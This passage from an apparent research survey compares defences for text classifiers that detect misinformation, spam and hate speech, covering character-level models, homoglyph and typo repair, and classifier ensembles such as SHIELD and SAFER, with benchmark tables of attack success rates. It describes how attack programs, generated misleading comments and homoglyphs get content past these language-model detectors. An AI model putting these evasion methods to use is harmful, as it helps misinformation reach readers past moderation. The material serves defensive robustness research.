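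The router's reliance on spaces probably limits the byte-level models. It learned its boundaries from the original model's tokenizer, so it may be fragile in some of the same ways. When Bao and colleagues penalised boundaries at spaces, the gap between clean and noisy accuracy shrank from 19.6 to 14.5 points, but accuracy fell on both, to 58.5% on clean text and 44.1% on noisy text.

Character input helped somewhat more in other experiments. In *KOMBO*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a Korean model on the individual letters that make up each written syllable and compared it with a strong word-piece model on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both were about 74% accurate on clean text. With 40% substitution typos, the letter-based model was 68% accurate and the word-piece model 62%. With swapped or missing letters, the two were within a percentage point of each other.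 Small units were not enough on their own, since an ordinary BERT trained on the same letters was only 65% accurate on clean text.

*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports average HellaSwag scores of 29.0% for a new byte-level design and 27.7% for a standard transformer, across clean text and five kinds of noise. Both scores are so close to guessing that the difference means little.

A model can also read text as an image. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), BERT lost 20% and 24% of its clean accuracy on two tasks at a 40% typo rate, while PIXEL, which reads small patches of rendered text, lost 4% and 7%. In principle, such a model should also handle homoglyphs well, because a Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" look almost the same once rendered.

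A model's training also affects its robustness. Tao and colleagues compared eight models pretrained in six different ways and found that noise in the text harmed some much more than others. After the same short additional training, all eight declined at nearly the same rate.

### When an attacker searches for the worst typo

The noise in these experiments was mostly random. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, instead tried every permitted edit to a film review until one changed the model's classification. The edits were adding, dropping or swapping letters inside a word, or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. A single edit reduced a word-reading model's accuracy from 79% to 59%, a character-reading model's from 70% to 33%, and BERT's from 90% to 46%.

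This reverses the order that Gröndahl and colleagues found. A model that reads whole words turns nearly every misspelling of "miracle" into the same "unknown" entry, so the attacker has one option for that word. A model that reads characters receives a different input for each of the roughly 150 ways to insert a single letter inside "miracle". Most of these insertions do little harm, so the model copes well with random typos, but an attacker with enough queries needs only one that works. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), which improved on earlier character-level attacks, also concludes that such attacks are not easy to defend against.

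### Tests on misinformation

Few researchers have tested character-reading models on misinformation. The most direct comparison is *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?* by Koenders, Schneider and colleagues (2021), who trained three models to separate true from false statements and then attacked about 40 false ones. Two of the models, RoBERTa and BERTweet (which was pretrained on tweets), read word pieces. The third, Flair, builds each word's embedding from a language model that reads text character by character.

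They report each attack's successes as a share of all statements. The table leaves out statements the model had already misclassified, as the usual attack success rate does.

| Attack | Changes | RoBERTa | BERTweet | Flair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 90% | 91% | 33% |
| Pruthi's typos | Characters | 38% | 33% | 25% |
| TextBugger | Both | 77% | 67% | 59% |
| PWWS | Words | 79% | 91% | 69% |
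| TextFooler | Words | 95% | 100% | 92% |

Flair was much harder to fool with DeepWordBug. The gap is far larger than the margin of error, which is about 17 points on so few statements. Flair had almost no advantage against TextFooler, which replaces words. Koenders and colleagues credit the way Flair uses context, but RoBERTa and BERTweet also use context, so Flair's character input is a more likely explanation for the DeepWordBug result.

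Flair was also the weakest classifier on clean text, with an F1 of 0.71 compared with 0.83 and 0.84 for the other two. Under DeepWordBug attacks, however, it caught 48% of all the false statements, while RoBERTa caught 10% and BERTweet 7.5%. A platform that expects mostly unaltered posts would do better with RoBERTa or BERTweet.

The result is hard to reconcile with that of Pruthi and colleagues, whose character-reading model was about as easy to fool as BERT. That model had trained on only several thousand film reviews, whereas Flair's language models had trained on a billion words, which may have taught them to handle unusual spellings. The 2021 study by Glenski and colleagues is another exception, since its ELMo models were no more robust to homoglyphs than the others. A likely reason is that reading characters helps only if the model has learned which ones correspond, and English text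 gives it little chance to learn that a Cyrillic "а" stands for a Latin one.

### Undoing look-alikes and hidden characters

Repair is most reliable when the altered text has only one plausible original. Standard Unicode normalization leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged, so a repair program also needs a table that maps each look-alike to its usual counterpart. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a table for Cyrillic, Greek and decorative letters. It also simplifies quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes zero-width characters and merges repeated spaces.

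Mady and colleagues tested it on detecting machine-written text, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts. Without repair, a detector trained on cleaned text caught 11% of machine-written texts with homoglyphs and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. Repairing the texts before detection raised both figures to 97%, the same as for unaltered text. A detector trained on the attacked texts but used without repair caught 86% of those with homoglyphs and 74% of those with zero-width spaces.

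The best results came from training on uncleaned text and repairing only the texts to be classified. Cleaning turned 35% of the texts from RAID, the collection that supplied the attacked examples, into exact copies of other texts, so cleaned training data no longer contained examples of those attacks. Repair made almost no difference on the other ten kinds of attack, including paraphrasing. On two collections without Unicode tricks, the main results with and without repair matched to four decimal places.

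The character attack in the 2021 comparison consisted entirely of homoglyphs. A complete look-alike table would have reversed all of them, but none of the six defences compared was a repair program. Such a table would also have reversed SINAI's look-alike attacks in InCrediblAE. Character-perturbed training may still help with changes that no table covers, but repair is the simpler defence against known homoglyphs.

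*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a broader set of rules developed at Meta. If a word contains too many punctuation marks and isn't a web address, the program replaces the marks with spaces and joins the single letters that remain. Other rules reverse decorative fonts and restore censored words such as "k\*\*\*".

Bitton and colleagues tested the rules on hate speech and on a task close to fact-checking, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. On the second task, the largest gain was 29.1%, for text with zero-width characters. The program handled about 77 texts per second on one server. They considered any method that needs knowledge of words, such as a spelling corrector, too slow for their purpose.

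They also asked security specialists to write 98 altered hate-speech texts. For half the session, the specialists could read the program's code and try to get around it. Repair raised the classifiers' average score on these texts only from 39.5% to 41.3%. Many of the texts contained changes the rules were not written for, such as ordinary typos or symbols in place of letters ("@" for "a").

### Recognising misspelled words

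Typos are harder to reverse than homoglyphs because one misspelling can have several possible originals. In the hate-speech tests, an ordinary spelling corrector raised the LSTM's F1 on text with swapped letters from 0.40 to 0.67, close to its score of 0.70 on clean text. For another word-level model, the corrector recovered less than half of the lost F1.

Pruthi and colleagues built a word recogniser to better repair text before classification. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same representation, so swapping inner letters has no effect. A small network processes these representations in both directions and predicts the correct word at each position. The researchers trained it on film reviews to which they had added typos.

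The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it does not recognise a word, it can leave the word unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or send it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. Pruthi and colleagues used each version to process text before it reached BERT, and attacked the whole system with all four kinds of edit. All figures are percentages.

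| Defence | Words wrong | Sensitivity | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spelling corrector | 11.2 | – | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, passes unknown words on | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, consults a second one | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
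| Recogniser, uses a neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The most accurate recogniser, which consulted a second recogniser, left 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the one that used the neutral word. But the neutral word protected BERT slightly better, and it also did better with the three other classifiers tested, by 1.6 to 3.6 points after one edit.

Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which measures how many different outputs an attacker can produce by misspelling a word. If 100 misspellings lead to 11 different outputs, the sensitivity is 11%. A recogniser that returns "a" whenever it fails, even if it fails more often, gives the attacker far fewer inputs to try on the classifier than one that guesses a different wrong word for each typo.

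All three versions of Pruthi's recogniser protected BERT far better than adversarial training did. But in a later comparison, *CharBERT* (2020), a model that adds character input to BERT, lost less accuracy under misspellings than either BERT with the recogniser or an adversarially trained BERT. That comparison used the weakest version of the recogniser, which passes unknown words on unchanged.

### Filtering comments on news

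No published experiment appears to have attacked a propaganda or rumour classifier protected by a repair program. The nearest test is in *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020), which uses Pruthi's recogniser as a filter for detectors that read both an article and the comments under it. Le, Wang and Lee trained a program to write comments that mislead these detectors. For example, under an article about why Hollywood no longer cast Renée Zellweger, it wrote "why do we need to ruin this season".

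On celebrity news, MALCOM's comments produced the attacker's chosen verdict 98% of the time against the detector used to train it. Le and colleagues then added a filter that removed any comment with more than one suspicious spelling or too little connection to the article's topic. With the filter in place, two programs that alter words or letters in existing comments succeeded about two thirds less often. MALCOM remained the most successful attack because its comments were fluent and on topic.

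The filter also removed about a third of the genuine comments, and its spelling check flagged MALCOM's comments less often than real ones. Real commenters make mistakes and use slang, while a language generator can spell perfectly. Spelling is therefore likely to be least useful for telling attackers from ordinary users when the attackers have the best tools.

### What repair misses and what it damages

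Repairing text rarely undoes a word substitution. In *TextBugger* (2018), a commercial context-aware spelling service corrected fewer than 10% of these substitutions. This is a large gap in misinformation detection, because Fazla and colleagues found that most of their successful attacks changed only one word. Attacks that rewrite a whole passage leave even less to repair.

Repair can also remove information that the classifier needs. On a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the recogniser with the neutral word reduced BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%, because it replaced correctly spelled names. Names are often essential in fact-checking. If the recogniser has no entry for "Bowie", the claim about David Bowie's record sales could reach the classifier without its subject. Passing unknown words on unchanged avoided this loss, and accuracy after two edits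 was still 81.5%, compared with 31% without a defence. This may therefore be the better choice for claims.

Dialect poses a similar risk. A corrector trained only on standard English may treat "finna", which means "about to" in African American English, as a typo and replace it with an unrelated word. The classifier would then label some groups' posts based on words they did not write.

Look-alike tables can damage text in other languages. Stripping accents turns the Spanish "papá" (dad) into "papa" (potato), and a table that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would turn most of the Russian word "рост" (growth) into Latin letters. Mady and colleagues tested only English and left other scripts as an open question. A more careful program could convert letters only in words that mix two alphabets, but it would miss English words, such as "peace", that an attacker can write entirely in Cyrillic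 look-alikes.

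## Combining several classifiers by vote

Text repair works only on alterations the repair program can recognise, and adversarial training protects best against attacks like those in the training data. An ensemble depends less on knowing the attack in advance. Several classifiers process the same post, and a rule combines their outputs into one label. A changed word that fools BERT may not fool RoBERTa, which has different weights and splits the text into different pieces.

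### Votes, averages and alarms

In a majority vote, each classifier predicts a class, and the ensemble picks the class with the most votes. An averaging ensemble takes the mean of its members' scores for each class and picks the class with the highest mean. The two methods can give different results. If three classifiers give a post propaganda scores of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, the vote is two to one for "no propaganda", but the average is 0.62, so an averaging ensemble flags the post.

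The case for voting rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose there are two classes and three classifiers, each wrong on 30% of posts, and their errors are independent, so that one member's mistake says nothing about whether another will make one. The majority is wrong if exactly two members err or all three do:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

The vote is therefore wrong on 21.6% of posts instead of 30%. With five such members, the figure is 16.3%.

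Voting works only if the classifiers are right more often than wrong. If an attack raises each classifier's error rate to 60%, a majority of three is wrong on 64.8% of posts and a majority of five on 68.3%, so adding classifiers makes the ensemble worse.

Salman and colleagues tested seven spam classifiers on messages with extra spaces and found that larger ensembles did worse. BERT alone caught 94% of the altered spam. A majority vote of the best three classifiers caught 80%, a vote of five caught 53%, and a vote of all seven caught 33%. Four of the seven caught less than 40% on their own, and in the full ensemble those four could outvote the other three.

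They also tried flagging a message if at least one member flagged it. This caught 97% of the altered spam with three, five or seven members, but false alarms on ordinary messages rose from 2.9% with three members to 11.4% with seven. If 5% of all messages are spam, about 35% of the messages flagged by the three-member ensemble would be legitimate, and about 68% of those flagged by the seven-member one. A platform could perhaps use this rule to choose posts for human review, but not to remove them automatically.

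### When members fail together

Voting also gives no gain if the classifiers make the same mistakes. If three classifiers all fail on the same 30% of posts, the vote fails on those posts too, and adding more similar classifiers does not help.

Most real ensembles fall in between. Suppose every member misclassifies the same 20% of posts and each also errs independently on an eighth of the rest, so that each is again wrong on 30% of posts overall. A majority vote of three is then wrong on 23.4% of posts, and a majority vote of five on 21.3%. Adding more members can't bring the error rate below 20%.

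Attacks create this kind of shared failure because classifiers trained on the same articles tend to learn the same cues, so replacing the word "miracle" can mislead several of them at once. An attacker who can query the ensemble makes the problem worse by searching until they find a text that most members misclassify.

The classifiers' errors can be far from independent, as the spam results show. On spam messages with extra spaces, BERT missed 5.9%, an LSTM 50.3% and fastText, a simpler classifier, 23.7%. If their errors were independent, all three would miss 0.7% of these messages. They all missed 3.3%, nearly five times as many. On unaltered spam, the figure was 0.3%.

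### What a mixed ensemble may give up

In the 2021 study, two of the character ensemble's three members were trained on text with altered characters, so they can outvote the third under a character attack. The mixed ensemble also has two such members, but they are a minority of its five members.

The table uses invented error rates to illustrate what this could mean. It assumes that there are two classes, that errors are independent, and that a member is wrong on 30% of posts under an attack it trained for.

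| Members without relevant training are wrong on | Attack | Character ensemble wrong on | Mixed ensemble wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Characters | 30% | 35% |
| 50% | Words | 50% | 35% |
| 40% | Characters | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | Words | 35% | 25% |

If members without relevant training do no better than a coin toss, the mixed ensemble covers both attacks but defends less well against changed characters. This disadvantage disappears if those members are right 60% of the time, because their votes then help the ensemble.

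This explanation is inferred rather than measured. Glenski and colleagues do not report how the individual members voted, and their tasks have three or four classes, so a class can win with less than half of the votes. Their results also fit the explanation only partly. The character ensemble was generally steadier than the mixed one under the character attack, as expected, but in the 3-way task it was also steadier under the word attack, where the mixed ensemble should have been steadier.

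In the spam study, Salman and colleagues replaced the original BERT in the three-member ensemble with one given limited adversarial training. The new BERT caught 80% of spam with homoglyphs by itself, but the majority vote caught only 49%, up from 45% with the original BERT, because the two weak members could still outvote the strong one.

A developer can avoid this by giving the members unequal weights. Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness through Dynamic Ensemble Learning*, combine BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. A separate model predicts how much weight each member should get for each text. A detector also checks for signs of an attack, and when it finds them, the more vulnerable members get less weight.

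Waghela and colleagues measured the ensemble's contribution by adding it to a single BERT that already had another defence, which adds noise to its input and hides some of the words. When deciding whether a sentence answers a question, this BERT was 35% accurate under attack by TextFooler. Adding the ensemble raised that to 61%, while accuracy on clean text fell from 87% to 86%. The test used the same attack programs that they list for generating training texts, so it is unclear how well the weighting would work against a new attack.

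### SHIELD: one network with several heads

Running several full classifiers is expensive. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, build an ensemble inside a single network instead. (Le and Lee also worked on MALCOM, the program that writes misleading comments.) They keep a trained classifier as it is, except for its last layer, which they replace with five small networks called prediction heads. Every head receives the same internal representation of the text and scores the classes separately. The combined score is

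*ŷ* = (1/*K*) × Σ *α_j* *w_j* *ỹ_j*

where *K* is the number of heads, *ỹ_j* is the score from head *j*, and *w_j* is a weight that the network computes from the text. The factor *α_j*, between 0 and 1, is partly random:

*α* = softmax((*w* + *g*) / *τ*)

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The random noise *g* varies from one query to the next, and the setting *τ* controls how evenly the shares are spread. With a low *τ*, one head can get 94% of the total.

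During training, the program also measures how sensitive each head's loss is to each word of the text. It favours head designs whose sensitivities differ, so if one head depends on "miracle", another should depend on something else.

The tests covered clickbait (32,000 examples), hate speech and film reviews. The table shows the percentage accuracy on clickbait under attack. The RNN is a small network that processes text in order, and the spelling corrector is Pruthi's word recogniser.

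| Classifier | Defence | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | None | 31 | 67 | 46 |
| RNN | Plain ensemble of five | 32 | 66 | 48 |
| RNN | SHIELD | 78 | 90 | 85 |
| BERT | None | 49 | 50 | 49 |
| BERT | Spelling correction | 41 | 51 | 60 |
| BERT | Adversarial training | 69 | 73 | 81 |
| BERT | SHIELD | 92 | 95 | 94 |

The plain ensemble of five RNNs was no more robust than a single RNN, as expected if the members fail on the same inputs. But with a convolutional network as the base model, a plain ensemble raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 57% to 78%, close to SHIELD's 81%.

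On clickbait, SHIELD protected BERT better than either adversarial training or spelling correction, and it lowered BERT's F1 on clean text only from 1.00 to 0.99. The gains were smaller on other tasks. Under TextFooler, SHIELD raised BERT's accuracy from 26% to 42% on hate speech and from 9% to 26% on film reviews, so most attacks on reviews still succeeded. Under PWWS, adversarial training did slightly better than SHIELD on hate speech, with 47% accuracy compared with 43%.

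The exact margins are uncertain. In a separate comparison covering 14 attack programs, Le and colleagues report that the undefended BERT was 64% accurate on clickbait under PWWS, rather than 49%. They used two attack toolkits, which might explain the difference. SHIELD's 94% is a large improvement over either figure.

The two parts of the design were also tested separately. When TextFooler attacked a RoBERTa clickbait classifier, accuracy was 37% with no defence, 57% with random weighting alone, 80% with varied heads alone and 93% with both. On film reviews, the corresponding figures were 6%, 13%, 7% and 39%, so neither part helped much on its own.

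### A sounder decision or one that is harder to probe

A defence can lower the attack success rate by reducing the number of altered versions of a post that get the wrong verdict, or by making those versions harder to find without reducing their number.

Attack programs usually search step by step, keeping each change that lowers the score for the correct class. Le and colleagues designed SHIELD to disrupt this search. Each edit can shift weight to a different head, so the attacker compares scores from different mixtures of heads. In their illustration, the attacker's best change is "dirty" to "dirrty", but the shifting scores lead the attacker to choose "pe0ple", which is less effective.

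Their tests can't fully separate the two effects, because every attack had to search against the defended model. One way to separate them would be to attack an ordinary BERT and then submit the successful texts to SHIELD, which would have no search to disrupt. Le and colleagues say their design mainly aims to dilute direct attacks, not those transferred from another model. Transferred attacks could be a weakness, because all five heads depend on the same unchanged layers. If an altered word makes those layers represent clickbait as ordinary news, every head receives the same misleading representation.

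*Searching for an Effective Defender* provides clearer evidence of the difference. It tests defences in which one BERT classifies many altered copies of a text. SAFER makes the copies by replacing random words with synonyms, and RanMASK makes them by hiding random words. BERT's predictions for the copies take the place of predictions from separate classifiers, and can be combined by averaging the scores or by vote. The table gives accuracy on news topic classification under the TextFooler attack, where an undefended BERT gets 19.1%.

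| Defence | Averaged scores | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Voting looks far more robust than averaging, although both use the same kind of model and altered copies and have identical accuracy on clean text. The benchmark paper attributes this to voting hiding the scores the attacker needs. Suppose 100 copies of an article each score 0.95 for "unreliable", and changing the word "miracle" lowers each score to 0.80. An averaging defence returns 0.95 and then 0.80, so the attacker keeps the change and looks for another. A voting defence returns 100 votes out of 100 both times, so the attacker sees no progress and gives up on that word, even though two more changes might have flipped the verdict.

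The figures for RanMASK fit this explanation. Voting adds 47 points when 5% of the words are hidden, but only 10 points when 90% are hidden. At 5%, the copies are nearly identical and tend to vote the same way, whereas at 90% they probably disagree more often, so the vote count reveals more to an attacker.

The benchmark's researchers still expect voting to help in practice, but they recommend averaged scores for showing that a new defence works. In content moderation, an attacker probably sees only whether a post stayed up. A platform that already hides its scores gains little from a vote that hides them again, so the averaged figures are a better guide to what the defence itself adds, which for SAFER is about 13 points rather than 60.

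### Can weak defences add up to a strong one?

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) argue in *Adversarial Example Defenses* that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one. They tested three combinations for image classifiers against an adaptive attacker who knew every detail of the system.

One ensemble combined a general classifier for handwritten digits with 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. Its designers expected that no attack could fool the general classifier and all the relevant specialists at once. He et al. added the classifiers' losses together and searched for an image that misled them all. They succeeded with every image they tried, and the classifiers agreed unanimously on the wrong digit. Fooling the ensemble took 81% more distortion than fooling a single classifier, but the changes were still small.

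Another combination used three programs that detect attacked images, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Evading all three took 60% more distortion than fooling an unprotected classifier, but people still could not see the distortion. The combination helped so little partly because one detector missed more than 90% of the images made to fool either of the others, so it added almost no protection.

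Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later reached a similar result in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, where they bypassed 13 published defences, including two ensembles. Nearly all the original papers included adaptive attacks, but these were too weak. The stronger attack on one ensemble, which combined high- and low-precision versions of a network, worked partly by targeting the components that mattered most. Tramèr and colleagues also found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often left a model less robust than adversarial training alone. They conclude that a defence needs a strong adaptive test before anyone can claim that it works, but not that the underlying ideas are worthless.

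One answer to this objection is to add more classifiers to the ensemble. *ATHENA* (2020) trains each classifier on a differently transformed version of the data, and each is a weak defence alone. According to the paper, two or three transformations rarely protect against every attacker, but weak defences can complement one another as their number and variety grow. By that standard, the ensembles in the 2021 study are small and uniform, with three or five copies of the same architecture.

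Another answer is to train the members to differ. Le and colleagues compared SHIELD with two such methods from research on images. One of them, diversity training, makes the members depend on different parts of the input. With convolutional networks on clickbait, its accuracies under the three attacks were 75%, 87% and 80%, about the same as SHIELD's 74%, 86% and 81%.

The other method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), makes the members disagree about the classes they consider less likely. On clickbait, it lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 45% to 19%. It probably didn't help there because clickbait detection has only two classes, which leaves each member with one less likely class and nothing to disagree about. On hate speech, which has three classes, ADP raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points. All the BODEGA tasks have two classes, so ADP is a poor fit for them. ADP is also one of the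 two ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues bypassed.

The objection may also be weaker for text than for images. The changes an attacker makes to an image are so small that they can grow by 60% and the image will still look the same. If an ensemble forces an attacker to replace five words of a claim instead of three, readers are more likely to notice, and the claim is less likely to keep its meaning. Homoglyphs are an exception, since an attacker can add more of them without changing how the text looks. However, the ensemble results for text come mostly from standard attack programs, and an attack built for a particular ensemble would be a much better test.

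### Recent tests on rumours

Ensembles play a small part in current work on protecting misinformation detectors. Wei and colleagues list four main defences against manipulated content, none of which is a voting classifier: detecting machine-written text, adversarial training, learning features that stay the same when the wording changes, and having several AI agents work together.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct recent test in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, using 6,425 tweets from the rumour collection Pheme. A language model rewrites each tweet several times without changing its meaning, five classifiers score the original and every rewrite, and the system averages all the scores. An adversarial example depends on particular words or characters, which most rewrites will no longer contain.

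The table shows attack success rates in percent. DeepWordBug changes characters, TFAdjusted replaces words, TREPAT rephrases passages, and ExplainDrive changes the most important words in several ways.

| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 57 | 58 | 44 | 75 |
| BERT, adversarial training | 51 | 49 | 40 | 63 |
| BERT with rewrites | 16 | 16 | 23 | 32 |
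| Waghela's weighted ensemble | 21 | 19 | 20 | 27 |
| Five classifiers with rewrites | 12 | 15 | 15 | 20 |

Both ensembles were much harder to fool than a single BERT with adversarial training. Most of the improvement came from rewriting alone. Adding four more classifiers lowered the attacks' success rates by a further 1 to 12 points, and helped most against TREPAT and ExplainDrive.

Chai and colleagues also derive a minimum probability that the averaged verdict is correct:

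P(correct) ≥ 1 − Σ *σ_m*² / ((*N* + 1) × *M*² × *δ*²)

Here *M* is the number of classifiers, *N* the number of rewrites, *σ_m*² the variance of classifier *m*'s scores, and *δ* the distance between the expected average score and the decision threshold. If every *σ_m* equals *δ*, the formula simplifies to 1 − 1/((*N* + 1) × *M*). The guaranteed minimum is then 0 for one classifier with no rewrites and 95% for five classifiers with three rewrites. But dividing by *M*² is valid only if the errors are uncorrelated, an assumption the voting arithmetic also relies on. If one misleading phrase survives in every rewrite, the errors don't cancel and the guarantee fails.

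A second experiment used the five classifiers, now trained on attacked text, and added a network that sets the weights. The network is designed to give less weight to a classifier whose scores vary a lot between rewrites, and to a rewrite on which the classifiers disagree. Under the attacks used in training, the system's F1 was 84.9%, compared with 78.0% for the best single classifier. Under an attack not used in training, it was 82.0%, compared with 68.0%. The ensemble's advantage was therefore about twice as large against the unfamiliar attack, where adversarial training is weakest. The elaborate weighting contributed little, since fixed weights scored only 1 to 2 points lower.

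All the methods in the second experiment faced the same stored attacked tweets, and stored attacks can make a defence look better than it is. The first experiment is limited in a different way, because its worst-case figure of 20% assumes that the attacker uses only one program. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on testing image defences, recommends trying many attacks on each image and counting the most successful one. If the four programs fooled the five-classifier system on entirely different tweets, an attacker who tried them all would succeed on about 62% of tweets. The true success rate for such an attacker lies between 20% and 62%. This kind of attack is realistic, since OpenFact chained several programs in InCrediblAE.

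### The cost of running an ensemble

Five separate BERT classifiers need about five times the memory and computation of one. Le and colleagues could not fit several BERT or RoBERTa models on their graphics card during training, so they compared SHIELD with ordinary ensembles only for smaller networks. SHIELD adds 8.3% to BERT's parameters and trains only the added ones. It classified texts about three times as fast as the ensembles whose members were trained to differ from one another.

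Methods that classify several versions of a text need more computation. *Searching for an Effective Defender* used 100 altered copies of each news item and 16 of each film review. With ten rewrites per tweet, the system from Chai and colleagues would need 55 classifier runs for every post, as well as a language model to produce the rewrites.

A platform could save money by sending a post to the full ensemble only when a cheaper classifier has low confidence in its prediction. This would probably fail against homoglyphs, because the models in the 2021 study usually had close to 100% confidence on tweets with changed characters, and many altered posts would never reach the ensemble.

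## Why results differ between misinformation tasks

SHIELD kept a BERT classifier 92% accurate on clickbait under attack by TextFooler, but only 26% accurate on film reviews. The defence, model and attack program were the same, so the difference came from the task and its data. The broadest comparison of misinformation tasks comes from BODEGA, for which Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attack programs against four classifiers on each of four tasks. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the classifiers, for untargeted attacks with unlimited queries.

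| Attack | Changes | Hyperpartisan news | Fact-checking | Propaganda | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | Words | 90 | 83 | 72 | 62 |
| Genetic | Words | 81 | 77 | 84 | 53 |
| PWWS | Words | 79 | 69 | 74 | 46 |
| TextFooler | Words | 77 | 70 | 72 | 46 |
| SememePSO | Words | 40 | 65 | 68 | 26 |
| BAE | Words | 60 | 53 | 21 | 24 |
| SCPN | Whole text | 82 | 66 | 54 | 41 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 33 | 31 | 26 | 19 |

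Genetic and SememePSO keep a population of altered texts and repeatedly change the most promising ones. BAE resembles BERT-ATTACK but can also insert words. SCPN paraphrases the text.

Rumours were the hardest task for seven of the eight programs, and hyperpartisan news the easiest for six. BERT-ATTACK beat DeepWordBug, the only program that changes characters, by 43 to 57 points. (The running text of the BODEGA paper gives DeepWordBug 25% on hyperpartisan news and 26% on fact-checking, but those are its BODEGA scores.)

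Performance on clean text was a poor predictor of robustness. BERT had an F1 of 0.94 on fact-checking and 0.64 on propaganda, yet BERT-ATTACK flipped 77% of the model's fact-checking verdicts and 70% of its propaganda verdicts.

### When only caught misinformation counts

The tasks fall in a different order under BODEGA's targeted attacks, which start only from misinformation that the classifier has detected. The table shows the published results averaged over the four classifiers.

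| Task | Non-credible share of data | BERT-ATTACK, untargeted → targeted | DeepWordBug, untargeted → targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 50% | 90% → 85% | 33% → 27% |
| Fact-checking | 51% | 83% → 76% | 31% → 26% |
| Propaganda | 29% | 72% → 84% | 26% → 51% |
| Rumours | 33% | 62% → 89% | 19% → 53% |

Rumour detection is the hardest task to attack in the untargeted setting but the easiest in the targeted one, where the attacker tries to get detected rumours past the classifier. Against Gemma 7B, the largest of the four classifiers, untargeted BERT-ATTACK flipped only 52% of verdicts, with an average of 977 queries. The targeted version got every detected rumour through, with an average of 202 queries.

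Success rates of 89% on caught rumours and 62% overall are compatible if credible threads are much harder to flip. If caught rumours made up a quarter of all threads, for example, the success rate on the rest would be about 53%.

Przybyła and colleagues don't explain why targeting affects the tasks differently, but class balance is a likely reason. Targeting made attacks more successful in the two tasks where most training texts are credible, and slightly less successful in the two balanced ones. A classifier trained mostly on credible texts may need strong evidence before it labels something a rumour, so removing one or two cues is enough to make it label the text credible. The targeted rates for rumours are probably based on little more than 100 threads, but a jump of 27 points is too large to be due to chance.

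For a platform that mainly wants to stop misinformation, the apparent robustness of rumour detection is therefore misleading.

### Text length and redundancy

The average input has 24 words in the propaganda task, 41 in fact-checking, 320 in rumour detection and 709 in hyperpartisan news. A longer text gives an attacker more words to change, but it also gives the classifier more evidence to fall back on. The two tasks with long texts are at opposite ends of the untargeted ranking, so length alone does not determine the outcome.

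Redundancy may explain part of the gap. A hyperpartisan article repeats its slant throughout, so an attacker can change a detail almost anywhere without changing the message. In a rumour thread, the first post makes the claim and the replies often drift away from it. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post also contains its own clues to credibility, which would force an attacker to make many changes.

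Long articles may also be easy targets because BERT can read at most 512 word pieces, fewer than an average article contains. An attacker has to alter only the part the model reads, while a human reader still sees the rest unchanged.

Long texts are much safer when attackers can make few queries. BERT-ATTACK needed an average of 76 queries per propaganda sentence and 153 per fact-checking text, but 860 per rumour thread and 910 per article. Przybyła and colleagues limited attackers to 50 queries in their later work on attacks with language models. The table compares BERT-ATTACK's success rates against BERT with and without that limit.

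| Task | Unlimited queries | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 70% | 35% |
| Fact-checking | 77% | 31% |
| Rumours | 44% | 5% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 96% | 0% |

The easiest task to attack becomes impossible under a 50-query limit because BERT-ATTACK first hides each word in turn to see which ones matter, and on long articles this uses up every query before it has replaced anything. This is partly a weakness of the program, since a version that picks words at random, and so starts replacing them immediately, fooled BERT on 11% of articles. A query limit still protects long texts far better than short ones against this kind of attack.

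### Style, facts and changes of meaning

Przybyła and colleagues checked how often the original label still applies after a successful attack. They examined 80 successful attacks by BERT-ATTACK on the BiLSTM, the 20 with the highest BODEGA scores in each task. The table shows how many texts had each kind of change.

| Kind of change | Hyperpartisan news | Fact-checking | Propaganda | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
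| Same meaning | 6 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Typo or punctuation | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Grammar | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Small change of meaning | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Change limited to minor sentences | 13 | – | – | 2 |
| Large change of meaning | 1 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

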